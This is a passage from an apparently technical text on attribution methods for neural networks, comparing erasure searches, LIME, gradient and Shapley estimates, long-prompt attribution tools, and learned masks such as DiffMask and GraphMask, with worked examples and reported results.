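|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | −1.17 | 72.78 | 5 hours |
| Random search | −0.58 | 55.78 | 5 hours |
| LIME | 2.15 | 52.02 | 2.5 hours |
| Anchors | 11.98 | 29.87 | 17 hours |
| Integrated gradients | 20.78 | 16.80 | 11 hours |
| Simple gradient (one pass each way) | 30.81 | 2.43 | 2.5 minutes |

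Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. The main comparison covered five datasets, each with an ordinary and a counterfactually trained network. Parallel local search had the best sufficiency in all ten cases and the best comprehensiveness in nine. LIME had worse sufficiency than random search in nine cases, with the largest gap on the SNLI sentence pairs, where LIME scored 20.00 and random search −1.54 (lower is better). LIME had better comprehensiveness than random search in seven cases.

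The comparison favours the search methods in two ways. They choose subsets using the same score that is later used to evaluate them, while LIME does not use it. They also had 1,000 runs for each subset size, while LIME produces one ranking for all sizes. When Hase and colleagues divided the 1,000 runs among the four sizes, search methods did better in 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME in 8. LIME's results on sufficiency show that it optimises that score poorly, but not that it gives a worse account of how the network used the full text.

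Hase and colleagues also checked the searches against exhaustive search on short film-review sentences, typically of ten tokens or fewer. Parallel local search found the best possible sufficiency and came within 0.01 points of the best comprehensiveness. This is a weak test, because ten tokens have at most 252 subsets of any one size, so 1,000 runs can cover nearly all of them. A medical report of 482 tokens has about $2 \times 10^{40}$ subsets of 24 tokens. On the fact-checking dataset, where the texts are also long, parallel local search was still improving when its runs ended.

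### Estimating a removal from the gradient

A gradient records how fast the output changes as each number in the input changes. It can therefore predict the effect of a removal without carrying it out. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of word $i$ and $b$ its replacement value. The Taylor expansion of the network's output $f$ around the original input is

$$f(\mathbf{x}_{e_i \to b}) = f(\mathbf{x}) + \nabla_{e_i} f(\mathbf{x}) \cdot (b - e_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}(b - e_i)^{\top} H_i \,(b - e_i) + \dots,$$

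where $H_i$ contains the second derivatives. Dropping everything after the linear term gives an estimate of the leave-one-out score:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}_{e_i \to b}) \approx \nabla_{e_i} f(\mathbf{x}) \cdot (e_i - b).$$

The estimated effect of replacing a word is the gradient times the change in embedding. If the replacement is a zero vector, this becomes the gradient times the input. One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every word at once. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) timed several methods on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Gradient times input took 0.63 seconds per review, while ReAGent, which replaces tokens and runs the model again each time, took 17.5 seconds.

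Gradient estimates save computation by assuming that the output changes linearly from the word to its replacement. This assumption fails for the function $f(x) = \min(1, 2x)$ at $x = 1$. The output is already at its maximum, so the gradient is zero, but setting $x$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. The gradient misses the whole effect, even though no other input makes $x$ redundant.

The simple gradient in the table above is an even rougher measure. Hase and colleagues summed the gradient over a word's embedding without multiplying it by the change in embedding, so its poor scores don't test the first-order estimate. Their Taylor search comes closer to testing it, because it uses gradients to predict which swap of tokens will help most and then runs the network to check the result. Taylor search did worse than random search on sufficiency in all ten comparisons, which suggests that linear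 predictions are often a bad guide to large changes in a text.

Integrated gradients corrects for saturation by adding up gradients along a path from the replacement to the original input. For a baseline input $\tilde{x}$, the importance of input $i$ is

$$(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\tilde{x} + \alpha(x - \tilde{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients gives the inputs values that add up to $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$. For $\min(1, 2x)$, the slope is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so $x$ gets the correct value of 1.

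### Redundant inputs

Redundancy is saturation across several inputs. A small function is enough to compare the methods:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\, x_1 + x_2), \quad \text{at } (1, 1), \text{ with a baseline of } (0, 0).$$

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times change | The function is flat at (1, 1). | 0 each |
| Leave-one-out | $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1 - 1$ | 0 each |
| Smallest sufficient subset | $f(1,0) = f(0,1) = 1$ | either input |
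| Integrated gradients | Each slope is 1 until the path reaches (0.5, 0.5), then 0. | 0.5 each |
| Shapley value | The first input restored adds 1 and the second adds 0. | 0.5 each |

Leave-one-out, subset erasure and Shapley values treat $x_1$ and $x_2$ as they treated "superb" and "moving". The gradient under-credits both inputs, as leave-one-out does, because both methods measure the effect of changing one input while the other is fully present. Integrated gradients splits the credit, as Shapley values do, because both methods also evaluate the model at points with much less evidence, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ still affect the output.

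In this example the gradient and leave-one-out both give exactly zero, so a better approximation of leave-one-out would not change the result. For $\min(1, 2x)$, leave-one-out gives the right answer, but the gradient approximates it poorly.

Integrated gradients splits the credit among words by following a path from each word's embedding to its replacement's, and the points in between correspond to no word. The method therefore requires the network to respond sensibly to such inputs. Hase and colleagues used the mask token as the baseline, so most of the path mixed real embeddings with mask embeddings. This may be one reason the method scored poorly in their comparison, though they did not test it separately.

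### Averaging over many partly erased inputs

LIME avoids gradients and mixed embeddings. It fits its linear model $m$ to the network's outputs on copies of the text with random words removed, by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi(x, \tilde{x}_i)\,\big(m(\tilde{x}_i) - f(\tilde{x}_i)\big)^2 + \Omega(m).$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is an altered copy, $\pi$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ penalizes complicated fits. The slope for each word is its importance. A linear model adds up the separate effects of words, so it cannot represent a pair of words that matter only together.

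The weights in $\pi$ also determine how LIME treats redundancy. The function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ has four possible erasures, and its output is 1 except when both inputs are missing. With equal weights, the best linear fit gives each input a slope of 0.5. If the weights are 1 for the full input, 0.5 when one input is missing and 0.1 when both are, the slopes fall to 0.2. As the weight on the empty input approaches zero, the slopes approach zero too, which matches leave-one-out. Two researchers using LIME with different weights can therefore disagree about whether a redundant word matters.

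The Shapley value has fixed weights. For $n$ parts, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big].$$

*MeClear* (2026), which applies the method to the stored memories of AI agents, explains that the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$. Averaging what each part adds over randomly sampled orderings therefore gives an estimate. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses 50 orderings for about ten passages, although it recommends more. This takes about 500 evaluations, against 1,024 for the exact calculation, and the reduction is far larger for a hundred passages. The sampling error can be noticeable. In the redundant pair, each ordering gives an input either 1 or 0, so 50 orderings leave a standard error of 0.07 around the true value of 0.5.

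Many estimators reduce this error by testing each subset together with its complement. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, prove why this works. Let $s_i$ be 1 when input $i$ is present and −1 when it is missing. A network that needs only one of two inputs, and one that needs both, can then be written as

$$u_{\text{either}} = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}s_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}s_2 - \tfrac{1}{4}s_1 s_2, \qquad u_{\text{both}} = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}s_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}s_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}s_1 s_2.$$

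Replacing a subset by its complement flips the sign of every $s_i$. The terms with a single $s_i$ therefore change sign, while the constant and the product $s_1 s_2$ stay the same. Fumagalli and colleagues show that the Shapley value depends only on the terms that change sign, so comparing a subset with its complement removes variation that does not affect the Shapley value. The two networks differ only in the other terms, so the Shapley value cannot distinguish redundancy from joint dependence.

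LIME and Shapley values both depend on the network's response to inputs with many parts missing. Hase and colleagues ran a version of LIME in which half the tokens were missing on average. The Shapley formula subtracts $1/n$ of the network's output on the empty input from every part's value, where $n$ is the number of parts. Suppose a network gives a ten-word review a probability of 0.95 for "positive", and gives an empty text 0.9 when it should give 0.5. This error lowers each word's Shapley value by 0.04, and their total from 0.45 to 0.05. It doesn't affect leave-one-out, which never uses the empty text.

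### Erasure for long prompts

A prompt for a large language model may contain hundreds of sentences, and every run of the model takes a lot of computation. Researchers usually remove whole sentences or passages, which they call sources.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a method related to LIME. It removes random sets of sources, keeping each source with probability one half, and fits a linear model to the log-odds of the response. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most of the weights to exactly zero. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which applies the method to single tokens, this sparsity can allow fewer runs than there are sources. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the context's 98 sentences accounted for most of the response, and 32 runs were enough, compared with the 99 that leave-one-out would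 have needed.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with other methods on three datasets and two small language models. They measured how far the response's log-probability fell after removing the top one, three or five sources, and how well the scores predicted the ranking of random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and gradient size. The method relies on responses depending on only a few sources. As evidence for this, they found that removing a single source usually changed the response's probability by less than a factor of two. This test would miss redundant sources, so responses may draw on more of the context than it indicates.

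AttriBoT keeps leave-one-out and makes it cheaper. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine four methods to approximate the scores of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | How it saves computation | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Caching | Reuse the model's calculations for text before the removed source. | About 1.6 times faster, with nearly identical scores |
| Hierarchy | Remove whole paragraphs first, then test sentences only in the important ones. | Correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's effect and the sum of its sentences' effects |
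| Smaller model | Measure the effect on a smaller model from the same family. | Correlation with the large model of 0.94 for 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for 1 billion |
| Screening | Select sources with the smaller model, then score them with the large one. | The 8-billion model's top ten contained 85 per cent of the sources with unusually high scores |

Together these made attribution more than 300 times faster than ordinary leave-one-out, and about 30 times faster than generating the response. Like leave-one-out, the approximation handles redundant passages poorly. If two paragraphs state the same fact, the hierarchy may discard both before testing any of their sentences. A smaller model may also depend on a passage for a fact that the large model can supply without it, and this could happen in a particular case despite an average correlation of 0.94.

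Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT can match ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less compute. They measure accuracy by agreement with leave-one-out, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how well scores predict the effects of random removals, the same kind used to fit ContextCite. Each group's measure therefore favours its own method. When sources repeat one another, ContextCite should differ from leave-one-out, and Liu and colleagues' measure counts that difference as an error.

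Other methods choose removals adaptively. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) updates its estimate of each source's weight after every run to choose the next set, with a limit of only 20 to 60 runs. *TracLLM* (2025) uses a guided search to find the responsible passages in very long contexts, where it describes Shapley methods as requiring a lot of computation or being less effective.

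Liaw and colleagues return to the Taylor expansion. They give each token a weight between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed from the attention calculation). Backpropagation gives the linear term exactly. The quadratic and higher terms contain too many numbers to compute, so their algorithm estimates them from derivatives in random directions. If the higher terms shrink quickly enough, a condition they call stability, the number of runs needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ and does not depend on the length of the prompt. They also prove that no algorithm using the same kind of information can do better by more than a constant factor.

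The experiment used only a 1-billion-parameter model and one prompt with twelve passages. Liaw and colleagues removed the passage containing the answer exactly instead of estimating the effect of removing it. The estimated size of the terms shrank over the first four orders, as the theory requires. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and note that twelve ordinary removals might have been faster. Strongly saturated outputs are difficult for any expansion of this kind. For example, every derivative of $\min(1, 2x)$ is zero at $x = 1$, so adding more terms does not help.

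All these methods for long prompts give each source a single score. SPEX (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) also looks for interactions, which are products such as $s_1 s_2$ in the formulas above. In those formulas, a negative sign indicated redundancy and a positive sign joint dependence. A prompt with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs, so SPEX assumes that only a few interactions are large and finds them with methods from error-correcting codes. Kang and colleagues report that SPEX handles about 1,000 parts, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods, and that it reconstructs the model's outputs on masked inputs up to 20 per cent more faithfully than methods with one score per part.

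*ProxySPEX* (2025) needs a tenth of the runs. It builds on the observation that large interactions usually occur together with smaller ones among the same parts. Decision trees represent this pattern well, so the method fits trees to the model's outputs and reads the interactions from the trees. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) agrees that the method needs fewer runs but finds the interactions hard for researchers to interpret. It also questions the comparison with human annotations, because the annotators marked individual words rather than combinations of words.

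### Better searches and stranger subsets

A more powerful search can make an explanation worse if the objective is flawed. On the medical reports, parallel local search reached an average sufficiency of −20.76 points, so BERT was about 21 points more confident on the fragments than on the full reports. LIME's fragments averaged −16.07. Lower scores count as better, but a search can reach such values by leaving out evidence against the prediction.

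Unfamiliar inputs make the problem worse. Hase and colleagues explain that subsets that push confidence towards 0 or 1 are easier to find when a network has not trained on incomplete texts. With counterfactual training, random search's comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell from 55.78 to 31.62. But on the medical reports, parallel local search still reached −20.33 with this training, so it could still find fragments that made the network more confident.

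A method that searches less thoroughly, or answers a different question, can therefore look more sensible. For the sequence 8, 8, 8, 1, 1, 3, a network that counts perfectly gives each 8 a Shapley value of 0.53, each 1 a value of −0.30, and the 3 a value of zero. The nonzero values mark all the digits that the network counted, including the two 1s, which are evidence against its answer, though they don't identify the smallest sufficient subset.

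This does not justify choosing a weak search because people like its results. A greedy search that stops early leaves more words, which may make a fragment easier to read without making it more faithful. Requiring comprehensiveness as well as sufficiency does not always fix the objective either. It would force a search to keep both "superb" and "moving", but in the counting example a single 8 passes both tests, because it gives "yes" alone and removing it from the full sequence changes the answer to "no".

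## Learning a mask, and predicting it from hidden states

A discrete search tests subsets one at a time, because a token is either in a subset or out of it. If mask entries can also take values between 0 and 1, the output has a gradient with respect to each entry, and gradient descent can adjust them all at once. This search is faster but has the same objective, so a mask fitted to one example can suffer from hindsight bias, as an exact search's result can. De Cao and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict the mask from the model's hidden states, which may not yet contain the answer.

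### Masks fitted to one example

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, fitted continuous masks to photographs. Their mask $m$ has a value of 1 for a pixel to keep, 0 for a pixel to remove, and something in between for a mixture of the pixel with a constant colour or noise, or for a partial blur. To find the smallest deletion that stops a network from recognising class $c$, they minimise

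$$\lambda \,\|1 - m\|_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x; m)\big),$$

where $\Phi(x; m)$ is the altered image and $f_c$ is the network's score for the class. The first term penalises the amount deleted. A reversed version looks for the smallest region that preserves the score. The optimisation takes about 300 steps per image.

Gradient descent can find a mask that lowers the score by adding misleading patterns instead of removing evidence. One mask left a pole intact but created sharp shapes in the sky beside it, and another added swirls along the rim of a cup. Fong and Vedaldi discouraged such patterns by shifting the mask slightly at random during optimisation, penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, and building the mask from a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells. These measures make fine patterns difficult to produce, but using them assumes that the evidence lies in smooth patches.

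The result depends on the weight λ, which has no obvious correct value. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) instead fixes the area of the mask, finds the mask of that area with the highest score, and then looks for the smallest area that reaches a chosen score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends this method because it avoids sensitivity to λ, though the user still has to choose the score.

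### Adding noise instead of removing parts

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, mask a hidden layer of an image network with noise. If a hidden unit has the value $R$, the next layer receives

$$Z = aR + (1-a)\,\varepsilon,$$

where the mask value $a$ lies between 0 and 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has the same mean and variance as the unit's values on ordinary images. The optimisation keeps the classification accurate while penalising the information that gets through, which Schulz and colleagues measure in bits. A unit whose value is one standard deviation above its mean counts for 0.64 bits at $a = 0.5$ and for none at $a = 0$.

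This measure overestimates the information on average and never underestimates it, so a region with zero bits is not necessary for the classification. Schulz and colleagues note that the network may still use such a region when no noise is added. Their guarantee, like that of a search, is therefore about sufficiency. They also report that the network usually gives the class a probability close to 1 after the optimisation, which they take as a sign that only evidence against the class has been removed. An exact search drops the 1s from the counting example for the same reason.

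Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, add noise to the word embeddings and try to preserve a hidden state rather than the prediction. They choose the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the noise for each word by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (-\log \sigma_i) + \frac{1}{K\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\,\frac{\|\Phi(\tilde{x}) - s\|^2}{\sigma_S^2}.$$

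Here $s$ is the original hidden state, $\Phi(\tilde{x})$ is the state computed from the noisy text, $K$ is the length of an embedding, and $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the hidden state, which puts layers on a common scale. The first term rewards noise and the second penalises any change in the state. If a lot of noise can be added to a word without changing the state much, the state contains little information about that word.

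The measure is suited to studying how information moves through the layers, but the prediction need not depend on everything a hidden state contains. *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022) argues that the measure does not show which class a word supports or how words work together.

### Gates that can close completely

A partial mask lets information through. Multiplying a word's embedding by 0.01 shrinks its numbers but keeps their proportions, and a later layer may scale them back up. De Cao and colleagues point out that only a mask value of exactly zero is certain to remove a token.

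A mask of zeros and ones avoids the leak but provides no useful gradient for training. Suppose a network computes a score for each token and keeps the token if the score is positive. A tiny change in the scores usually doesn't change which tokens are kept, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. When a score crosses zero, the output jumps. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, gets around this by sampling many masks and making the successful ones more likely, but its gradient estimates vary greatly from one sample to the next.

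*Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) introduced the Hard Concrete distribution as a way to delete weights from a network during training. The distribution produces random mask values, or gates, that are often exactly zero but still have usable gradients. Each gate has an adjustable location γ, and raising it makes the gate more likely to be open. Sampling a gate takes three steps.

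1. Sample. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and compute $s = \sigma\big((\log u - \log(1-u) + \gamma)/\tau\big)$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a low temperature τ pushes $s$ towards either end.
2. Stretch. Compute $\bar{s} = s\,(r - l) + l$, where $l$ is below 0 and $r$ is at least 1, so that some values fall below zero.
3. Clip. Set $z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$, which turns all the negative values into exact zeros.

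The probability that the gate is not zero is

$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma\Big(\gamma - \tau \log \frac{-l}{r}\Big).$$

De Cao and colleagues use $\tau = 0.2$, $l = -0.2$ and $r = 1$, which makes this $\sigma(\gamma + 0.322)$. A gate with a location of 0 is therefore open 58 per cent of the time. If $u$ is 0.4, then $s$ is 0.12, the stretch turns it into −0.06, and the gate closes. If $u$ is 0.7, then $s$ is 0.99 and the gate has a value of 0.98. (Their appendix prints the stretch with $l$ and $r$ exchanged, which would close the gates that should be open.)

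The number of tokens kept is now a sum of probabilities that each change smoothly with γ. The output also has a gradient, except through the gates that closed in that sample. As training pushes the locations far above or below zero, most gates become almost always open or almost always closed.

De Cao and colleagues tested how well this works as a search, using a small recurrent sentiment classifier and film-review sentences of up to 25 words, which are short enough for an exact search. They fitted Hard Concrete gates separately to each sentence. The gates found an optimal subset for 33 per cent of the sentences, compared with 9 per cent for REINFORCE, and their overlap with the optimal subset (F1) was 81 per cent, compared with 74 per cent.

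### Predicting the mask

DiffMask (Differentiable Masking), a method from De Cao and colleagues, explains a model's prediction by predicting the gates from the hidden states up to layer ℓ.

1. Run the model on the full text and record its hidden states.
2. At every layer up to ℓ, give each token's embedding and hidden state to a small network, which votes to keep or drop the token. A single vote to drop is enough.
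3. Replace the embedding of every dropped token with a vector $b$.
4. Run the model again on the altered text and compare the two outputs.

If $v_i^{(k)}$ is the vote on token $i$ at layer $k$, the gate and the altered embedding are

$$z_i = \prod_{k=0}^{\ell} v_i^{(k)}, \qquad \hat{x}_i = z_i x_i + (1 - z_i)\, b.$$

Training adjusts the voting networks and the replacement vector $b$ but not the model. It uses a whole dataset and the objective of subset erasure, with the same limit $m$ on the divergence $D$ between the two outputs. To turn this limit into something that gradient descent can handle, De Cao and colleagues use a Lagrangian:

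$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \min_{\phi,\, b}\; \sum_{x} \Big[\, \|z\|_0 + \lambda\,\big(D(f(x)\,\|\,f(\hat{x})) - m\big) \Big].$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the weights of the voting networks, and $\|z\|_0$ is the expected number of tokens kept. The multiplier λ adjusts the penalty automatically. It rises while the outputs differ by more than $m$, which discourages dropping tokens, and falls when they differ by less. The gates start with a location of about 5, at which each is open 99.5 per cent of the time, so training begins with nearly the full text and removes tokens gradually.

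The limit was fairly loose. For sentiment, $m$ was 0.5, which would allow a two-label classifier's confidence to fall from 0.95 to 0.5. Training also uses a single λ for the whole dataset, so in effect it limits the average divergence, and individual texts can exceed the limit.

After training, a token's score is the probability that its gate is not zero. Explaining a new text takes one run of the model and no search. Earlier researchers had also predicted masks for speed. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) notes that optimising a mask takes hundreds of runs per input, while a network trained to predict masks needs only one. But a predictor that reads the whole input, or the model's last layers, can infer the answer and then keep only the tokens that support it. DiffMask therefore bases each layer's prediction of which tokens to keep only on what the model has computed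 up to that layer.

A variant of the method masks hidden states instead of inputs. At layer ℓ, the small network takes a token's hidden state and determines whether to replace it with a vector learned for that layer. The model then recomputes everything above. This shows where the model stores the information it still needs, whereas masking inputs shows which tokens a predictor can already identify as unnecessary at layer ℓ.

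### Counting digits again

The counting network shows why the restriction helps. Its first stage processes each digit separately, together with the pair 8 and 1, so every 8 has the same hidden state after this stage. A predictor that reads these states must treat all the 8s alike, so it cannot keep just one. Dropping all the 1s would preserve the answer for 8, 8, 8, 1, 1, 3 but change it for 8, 1, 1, and the hidden state of a 1 contains no information about how many 8s there are. To preserve the answers across the dataset, the predictor must keep all the 8s and 1s, but it can drop the other digits.

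DiffMask did exactly this. It kept everything when it predicted the mask from the digits' embeddings alone, because those embeddings don't encode which pair the question is about. It attributed the answer equally to the 8s and 1s when it used the hidden states after the first stage.

De Cao and colleagues measured how far several methods' attributions were from this equal split across the test set. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. DiffMask scored 0.00, Schulz and colleagues' method 0.18, Guan and colleagues' method 0.24, and both exact erasure and integrated gradients 0.27. Giving all the credit to a single 8 in the sequence 8, 8, 8, 1, 1, 3 would score 0.42.

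The comparison favours DiffMask. De Cao and colleagues re-implemented the competing methods themselves and used the version of Schulz and colleagues' method that fits a mask to each example. The equal split is also their own interpretation of a tiny model, with only two numbers in each of these hidden states. They infer, plausibly, from the model's accuracy that the recurrent layer gives each 8 and each 1 equal weight. A predictor that gives equal scores to equal states will almost certainly match a reference that does the same.

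### Removing the prediction step

Making the mask differentiable does not prevent hindsight bias. Better evidence for this comes from fitting DiffMask's gates to each example separately, as a search would, with the rest of the method unchanged. On the question about where the Broncos practised, the fitted mask keeps little except the answer, much as exact erasure does. The same gates work well when a network predicts them.

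The failure was more extreme with hidden states. When fitted to one film review, DiffMask dropped every hidden state in every layer. It had also learned a replacement vector for that review alone, which can evidently produce the right label on its own. A vector shared by a whole dataset cannot do this, because different texts have different labels. When De Cao and colleagues also removed the learned vector, the masks showed no meaningful pattern.

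Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, measured how much the prediction step contributes. A graph neural network processes items, called nodes, that are connected by edges. In each layer, every node receives a message along each of its edges and combines the messages into a new hidden state. Their method, GraphMask, uses a small network to predict which messages the graph network doesn't need, based on each message and the states of the two nodes it passes between. GraphMask replaces each dropped message with a learned vector, because deleting the edge would also change the number of messages a node receives, which can disrupt such networks.

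They tested GraphMask on another counting task. The input is a node with 6 to 12 coloured edges and a pair of colours, and the network decides whether more edges have the first colour than the second. The trained network made no mistakes. When the answer is yes, a correct explanation should contain every edge of the two given colours and no others. In the table, precision is the percentage of returned edges that belong to this set, and recall is the percentage of the set that the method returned.

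| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMask, predicted | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| Schulz and colleagues' noise, predicted | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| GNNExplainer (a soft mask fitted to each example) | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| Exact erasure | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |

The two versions of GraphMask use the same kind of gates and the same objective, but F1 rises from 41.2 with fitted gates to 99.4 with gates predicted by a network. Like exact erasure, the fitted masks mostly keep edges that belong in the explanation but miss most of the other edges that belong there. They prune too aggressively, and predicting the gates corrects this here.

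In the same table, integrated gradients reached 90.8 without any predictor, because the method spreads credit over redundant inputs and Schlichtkrull and colleagues counted negative scores as well as positive ones. Prediction is therefore not the only remedy on this task, and it is not always enough. Schulz and colleagues also have a version of their method in which a second network predicts the noise. Schlichtkrull and colleagues adapted it so that it could not read later layers, but it scored only 52.6. This version differs from GraphMask in its gates, replacement and penalty, any of which could explain the gap.

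Common evaluations can also hide the benefit of predicting masks. Schulz and colleagues recommend fitting a mask to each image because fitted masks did better than predicted ones on photographs. With a ResNet50, the fitted masks scored 0.572 against 0.536 on a test that removes image tiles in order of importance, and 0.620 against 0.484 on locating the object. But neither test penalises a mask for leaving out evidence that the network used but did not need, so neither can detect hindsight bias.

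### Results on larger models

Real text has no reference explanation, so De Cao and colleagues first checked that masking did not damage the model. They used a 12-layer BERT fine-tuned on the film-review sentences. Its F1 score on the validation set rose from 37.9 to 38.3 per cent when DiffMask dropped 46.3 per cent of the tokens, and to 38.9 per cent when it dropped 67.6 per cent of the hidden states. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the scores had standard deviations of 0.05 for inputs and 0.03 for hidden states.

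These figures show that the masks are stable and preserve overall performance, but not that the model ignored what DiffMask dropped, since masks found by search could pass the same check. A high percentage of dispensable states is also unsurprising. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, removed individual neurons from image networks, choosing them separately for each image by the size of the gradient times the neuron's value. They could remove about half without changing the output, though many of those neurons were probably already zero for that image.

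BERT allows a stricter check because the classifier on top of it uses only the final hidden state of a special token added to the start of every text. A correct explanation of the last layer must therefore rank this state first. DiffMask did so for 99 per cent of the validation sentences, and Schulz and colleagues' method for 71 per cent. Although the model needs the special token as a place to store information, the token was dispensable as an input, perhaps because BERT can reconstruct such markers in later layers.

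DiffMask's patterns for ordinary words were plausible. It dropped determiners, pronouns and punctuation and kept adjectives and nouns. It kept strongly positive or negative words for more layers than neutral ones.

For question answering, De Cao and colleagues used a 24-layer BERT and the SQuAD dataset. In the Broncos question, DiffMask tended to keep the question's words, the verb "practice" in both passage sentences, and the names that could be answers. It kept one wrong candidate, "Santa Clara Marriott", the hotel where the Broncos stayed, until layers 13 to 16, where De Cao and colleagues say the model "realizes" that the hotel is irrelevant. This is more informative than the exact search, which gave no indication that the model had compared its answer with anything.

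In the highest layers, DiffMask dropped more than 95 per cent of the tokens, and BERT still gave its original answer more than 90 per cent of the time. A mask that keeps so few tokens is close to what a search would return. The hidden states near the output contain the answer, so a predictor that reads them can also prune with hindsight. DiffMask's contribution is the sequence of masks from layer to layer, and looking only at the top layer's mask loses most of the protection against hindsight.

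Schlichtkrull and colleagues applied GraphMask, which predicts masks from hidden states, to a three-layer graph network that answers questions by combining several documents. GraphMask kept 27 per cent of the edges, and accuracy fell by 0.4 per cent. Of the edges it kept, 52 per cent were in the bottom layer. When they fitted the gates to each example instead, only 0.4 per cent of the kept edges were in the bottom layer and 91 per cent were in the top one. As an independent check, they removed all the messages in a layer. Accuracy fell by 26 per cent for the bottom layer and 7 per cent for the top layer, which is consistent with the predicted masks but contradicts the fitted ones.

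Integrated gradients, which had done well on the coloured edges, gave the bottom layer only 11.3 per cent of the credit. Schlichtkrull and colleagues explain that the method passes through states where the upper layers' edges are only partly present, which weakens the gradient reaching the layers below. A method that works on a one-layer network can therefore fail on a deeper one.

GraphMask also showed how the network uses coreference edges, which connect expressions that refer to the same thing. An earlier test that removed all of these edges had suggested that they contributed little. GraphMask kept some of them, and only 2.3 per cent of the ones it kept duplicated an edge between identical names, compared with 32.4 per cent of all coreference edges in the dataset. The network seems to rely on coreference edges when matching names is not enough, which an average over all questions can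 hide.

Some networks have gates of their own, but these mostly rescale messages, so a low gate value does not mean that the message is unimportant. In one system for semantic role labelling, the task of finding who did what to whom in a sentence, removing the 42 per cent of messages with the lowest gate values lowered F1 by 16.1 per cent. On the same task, GraphMask removed 96 per cent of the messages from the best model with a loss of 0.62 per cent.

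### What the predictor learns for itself

DiffMask's predictor is a trained network and can learn things that the model never uses, so De Cao and colleagues overstate their case when they say that DiffMask reveals what the model "knows" at each layer. In the question-answering experiments, it dropped conjunctions at the embedding layer, on average, before BERT had processed the text. At that layer the predictor has little information except which word it is reading, so it must have learned from the dataset that words such as "and" rarely affect the answer. BERT may still use "and" in a particular question.

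The same doubt applies to the higher layers. When BERT gave a wrong answer, DiffMask kept the words of the correct answer about 60 per cent of the time, which De Cao and colleagues interpret as a sign that the correct answer was still a candidate. But nouns and proper nouns make up 84 per cent of the answers in SQuAD, so a predictor could learn to keep names in general. Their interpretation would be more convincing if DiffMask kept the correct answer more often than other names in the same passage.

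Comparing layers helps to separate the two explanations. If the predictor can mask out the hotel using the hidden states at layer 16 but not using the embeddings, the layers in between must have added the information it needed. BERT may not use that information itself, since a hidden state can contain information that no later layer uses. To find out, a researcher would have to change that information in the hidden state and check whether the answer changes.

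Even when the mask is predicted, the altered input is still unfamiliar to BERT, which never encountered the vector $b$ in training. The optimisation chooses $b$ and the gates together to preserve the output, so it could find a combination that works for reasons unrelated to missing words, as happened when Fong and Vedaldi's masks added shapes to the sky. Sharing one vector and one set of voting networks across the dataset makes such combinations harder to find but does not rule them out. Training the model on incomplete texts might help, but the explanation would then describe a different model.

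DiffMask has the same limitation that critics found in Guan and colleagues' measure. DiffMask gives the 8s and the 1s the same score and does not show that the 1s are evidence against "yes".

Finally, predicting a mask can avoid wrongly omitting a feature, but it can also keep an irrelevant one. In the loan example, a search could omit the applicant's age because it counted in the applicant's favour. A predictor that reads an early layer would probably keep age, since it can change the decision for other applicants. But it would also keep age for an applicant whose income was so low that the model would have refused the loan at any age. Keeping a feature means only that the predictor could not safely rule it out at that layer, so an auditor would need further evidence to tell whether age influenced a particular refusal.

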